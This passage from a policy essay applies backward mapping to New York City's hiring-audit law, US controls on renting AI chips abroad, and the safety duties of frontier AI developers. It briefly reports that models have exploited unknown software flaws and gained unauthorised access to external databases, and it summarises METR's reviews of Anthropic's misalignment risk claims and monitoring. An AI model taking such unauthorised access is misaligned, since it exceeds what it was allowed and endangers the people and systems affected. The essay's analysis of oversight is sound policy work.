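The fourth provision comes most directly from starting with the employer's decision. It calls for an explanation of a low ratio instead of banning every tool that has one, because ratios based on small numbers can mislead. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The city already lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but this is a crude solution because it hides the results for small groups. A group that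 meets the threshold can also still be too small for a reliable result if the employer has few applicants.

The new rule could also backfire if employers gave up the software and had people sort the applications without any audit. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that human decision-makers have biases of their own, and that restricting automated systems can make decisions slower and perhaps less accurate. The agency could check for this by asking a sample of employers to calculate the same ratios for applications that people sorted. Without that comparison, the agency could not conclude from a fall in the number of biased tools that hiring had become fairer.

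Anyone drafting these provisions now has evidence the council didn't have in 2021. But people foresaw the coverage problem without Elmore's method. In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the research institute Data & Society complained that the agency's draft rule defined the tools more narrowly than the council had intended. In the last round of public comments, in January 2023, civil society groups frequently asked the agency to remove the "substantially assist" condition. Industry groups asked to keep it, and it stayed. Backward mapping could have shown officials the drawbacks of keeping it, but they would still have had to choose between the two sides.

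### Changes since the review

The city has begun to deal with its enforcement problems. After the Comptroller's review, the agency agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could show whether a recruiter weighs a score against other evidence or just works down the ranking. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency also had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and it advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Samuel Levine, who runs the agency, has emphasised enforcing existing laws.

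More inspectors will help against employers that are breaking the law, but they cannot penalise an employer whose tool falls outside the definition. Closing that gap requires changing the agency's rule or passing new legislation. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* orders a study of how these tools affect employees, which could supply some of the evidence the council lacks.

*New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes bills from some state legislators that would go further. The bills would cover tools even when a human manager has the main say, and would let applicants and employees sue the developers and vendors as well as the employer. Vendors would then have their own reason to fix a biased tool, and applicants could sue without waiting for the city to act. Applicants would still have to find out that an employer had used the tool on them,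 so the bills would work best alongside notices that employers actually send.

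## Working backward to chip controls and duties on frontier developers

New York's law left employers to judge whether it covered their own hiring tools. US export rules give similar freedom to companies that sell or rent out AI chips, because the rules depend heavily on what a seller knows about its customer. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have even more freedom, since they run most of the tests that could show a model is dangerous.

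### Renting chips to a stranger

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The purpose is to limit the computing power, or compute, that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. But a company can use a chip without owning it by renting time in another country's data centre over the internet.

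Suppose an operator in Malaysia has 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips that it bought legally. A firm registered in Singapore offers to rent all of them for a year, and someone on the operator's sales team suspects that the firm's parent company is Chinese. The target behaviour is the operator's decision to sign or refuse. A map could also start from a reseller's decision about whether to ship chips to that firm, the kind of decision that earlier controls mainly dealt with.

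Stated as an operation, the objective is for the operator to find out who ultimately owns a large customer before giving it access, seek a licence or refuse if the owner is Chinese, and check again when the customer's use changes. The intended effect is to reduce the compute that Chinese AI developers get from American chips.

Rules from earlier in 2026 came close to covering this decision. A January rule in the Federal Register required exporters seeking licences for China to list remote users from China and seven other countries or territories. Buyers were also expected to screen their customers. In May BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. But the operator in Malaysia isn't Chinese-owned and already has its chips. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia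 AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the May guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

A rule in effect since 19 November 2026 does apply to data-centre operators. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to Chinese companies. It also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought chips for local customers and now wants to rent them to a Chinese company has to apply, even if it took no part in the original export. Operators that were already supplying Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

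The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running for a year at 40% of their top speed, those chips could do about 10²⁵ operations.

### From the operator up to Congress

The operator knows more about the customer than anyone above it. It sees the contract, who pays and where the logins come from, and it can cut off access within minutes. It may struggle to trace ownership through several shell companies, and it has a good reason not to try, because 2,000 chips rented at $2 per chip per hour bring in about $35 million a year.

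The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 set the maximum civil fine at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the transaction's value is the year's rent and 30% of the rent is profit, the operator gains $10.5 million and risks a $70 million fine. The fine alone deters the operator only if the chance of getting caught is above 15%. Losing the right to buy American chips could cost the operator far more, so that threat probably matters more.

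In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur, so refusing to ask questions is not a safe defence. But it is still hard to prove what a sales manager in another country suspected.

A chip maker such as Nvidia can see the orders it receives and refuse the next one, which gives it influence over any operator that will want newer chips. It usually can't see who logs in to use the chips, or where a reseller's customers send the chips they buy. It could make each sale conditional on the operator reporting its largest customers. But a rival might offer easier terms, so the condition would work better if the law imposed it on every chip maker.

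BIS can refuse licences, fine companies and bar them from buying American chips, but it cannot see inside the data centres. NTD reported that it was unclear how many chips companies had exported in the year after the government stopped enforcing an earlier worldwide rule. The November rule requires licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, citing the risk of diversion, in which someone passes chips on to a barred buyer. More licensing staff in Washington could handle those applications, but checking a rental takes inspectors who can visit a site abroad, with the host government's permission, and read the records of who used which machines.

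BIS also has to enforce a rule it did not write. Its press release credits the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. That doesn't make the rule bad, but licensing officers are most likely to know which conditions exporters ignore. Operators can still point out problems in comments to BIS until 19 January 2027.

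Congress can pay for inspectors and settle how far export law covers renting chips. Export controls developed around goods that cross borders, but when chips are rented remotely, only data crosses the border. The November rule deals with this by regulating what the chips are used for, though Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about past rentals contestable. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a Remote Access Security Act to close the rental gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

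The November rule therefore targets the right decision, but the operator has little reason to look closely, and BIS is unlikely to notice if it doesn't. A Chinese company could also avoid the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators. The rule adds up compute only across "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to work as one. None of the operators would cross the limit or know about the other rentals.

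A better policy would keep the licence and also require operators to identify the ultimate owner of any customer renting more than, say, 100 advanced chips, and to report the name and quantity to BIS. BIS could then add up the rentals, if it had staff to check a sample of them. Honest operators would bear much of the cost, and some customers would switch to other chips to avoid giving their details to a foreign government. Whether this is worth it depends on how much compute Chinese companies get by renting chips, which BIS would not know until the reports came in.

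### A dangerous test result

For a developer, the decision happens inside one company. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's frontier AI law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Four days before a release, a testing team might find that the new model can break into a water company's control systems. The team could report the result and press for a delay, or accept a quick fix that nobody has tested properly.

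The objective could be for the team to send its finding within a day to someone who can stop the release and whose pay doesn't depend on it, and for that person to record a reason before the model goes out. The intended effect is that fewer models are released with a serious danger their developer already knew about.

The team understands the result best but may have neither the time to investigate it nor the authority to stop the release. Its members may fear for their jobs. Managers have the authority, but a delay costs money and can put the company behind a competitor. Even if they promise in advance to stop, they can withdraw the promise later. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Nathan Calvin's complaint that the AI company Anthropic had withdrawn such a promise. The third version of its safety policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the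 company could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

An outside evaluator has less to lose from a delay, but it depends on the company for evidence. For example, three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on goals nobody intended (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

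Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do that much harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

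An evaluator can therefore check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion, and can find weaknesses that the public would miss. But it can't learn from a company's report what the company never looked for. A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities is also little help to a team testing a more capable model. The team has four days, whereas the review came out on 20 October, about three months after the period it assessed.

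Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic gave METR researchers access to its internal systems similar to an employee's. METR published two further assessments in November, using far more private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

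The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR learned more from closer access, but readers still had to take much of it on trust. A regulator with a legal right to the redacted material could check it.

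### What three laws would change

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) mostly leaves the decision with the company. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a frontier model. The Act protects employees who work on those risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but these are mostly harms that have already happened, so a bad test result would not usually count. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois.

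*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two federal proposals that would go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

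| | What the testing team could do | Who could stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| **California's Act** | Report the danger with legal protection from retaliation | The company |
| **MONITOR Act** | Put the result in the evidence for the approval the model needs | The company or the federal government |
| **SAFE AI Act (draft)** | Show the result to a government evaluator inside the company | The company or the federal government |

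Under California's Act, managers who want to release a model must consider how their published summary will look and whether they are violating their own framework. That may be enough for a cautious company. Ziosi and colleagues describe the Act as a way to gather evidence for later policy and do not think it should be the final policy.

MONITOR would make managers wait for an answer, which would remove much of the pressure to decide within four days. The bill would also give them a reason to leave an alarming result out of the application. The regulator would need access to the raw test records, and the team would need protections like California's. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so developers would have some existing practice to build on.

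The SAFE AI draft comes closest to the policy reached by backward mapping, because it would put a government evaluator near the people who find the problem. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also argued for requiring independent monitors inside companies. The government evaluator could hear about the water-company result on the day the team found it, but would need the right to attend the relevant meetings and might become too friendly with the staff after a few years in the same office. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start. The White House is moving faster on a related idea and has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

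A rule that started from the team's decision might combine parts of all three. A written finding of serious danger would go to the evaluator within a day and pause the release for ten days. The regulator could then lift or extend the pause. Managers might respond by discouraging written findings, so the evaluator should be able to read the test results without waiting for a report.

### Starting from 10²⁶ operations

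California's Act defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Someone choosing a policy instrument first would like such a threshold because it is easy to apply and a developer can estimate the figure in advance. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is to multiply the model's parameters (its adjustable values) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

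The threshold also spares small companies. On H100s running at 40% of top speed and costing $2 an hour each, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, so no developer would cross the threshold by accident. A regulator can also compare a developer's compute figure with its chip use before judging how dangerous the model is.

But the threshold now misses many of the models people would naturally worry about. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), that figure includes later stages of training, which California's definition also counts.

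A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still be above the line, which would make the company a frontier developer under the Act. But the duty to publish a risk summary depends on the particular model, so if the testing team found its problem in a model below the line, the Act would not require the company to publish anything about it at release. Anthropic publishes long safety reports anyway, but another developer might not.

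The gap will probably grow as algorithms improve. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027. A company could perform nearly that many operations in a year while keeping its chip rentals just below the November rule's limit. backslashN worries about the same trend because many proposed international agreements depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many harmless models.

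A different measurement would also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, along with other measurements. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool, but it leaves out the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

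The alternative is to regulate the company. A law could cover any developer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research, and apply to all its models, including those it uses only internally. California already does part of this by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Regulating the company suits the testing team's problem better, because bonuses, reporting channels and the power to delay a release usually stay the same from one model to the next.

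The main weakness of covering companies by their spending is that a small company with an efficient method could train a dangerous model and stay outside the law. A large company might also face pointless paperwork for a simple translation model. Ziosi and colleagues include the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that California still has to make well. It may be best to use spending to decide which companies need reporting channels and evaluators, and compute to identify other developers for a closer look. The duty to report a dangerous result should apply to any developer that finds one, however much compute it used.

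### When it is better to start at the top

Forward mapping works better than backward mapping when one central body can block the act. Congress can forbid developers to release an advanced model without permission and name the office that grants it. A developer then needs only one approval, and the public can see whether it released the model without that approval. A ban on shipping a chip directly to a particular country is similar, because a few companies design almost all advanced chips and their shipping departments can follow a clear order. Studying each department's habits first would add little.

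The legislature also has to set the goal. Congress could learn from a study of testing teams why the teams stay silent, but it would still have to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster is too high.

Even then, drawing the second map, as Elmore later recommended, can show the limits of the central power. An approval required at release doesn't cover a model that the company uses only internally, and a ban on shipping chips doesn't stop people abroad from using them remotely.
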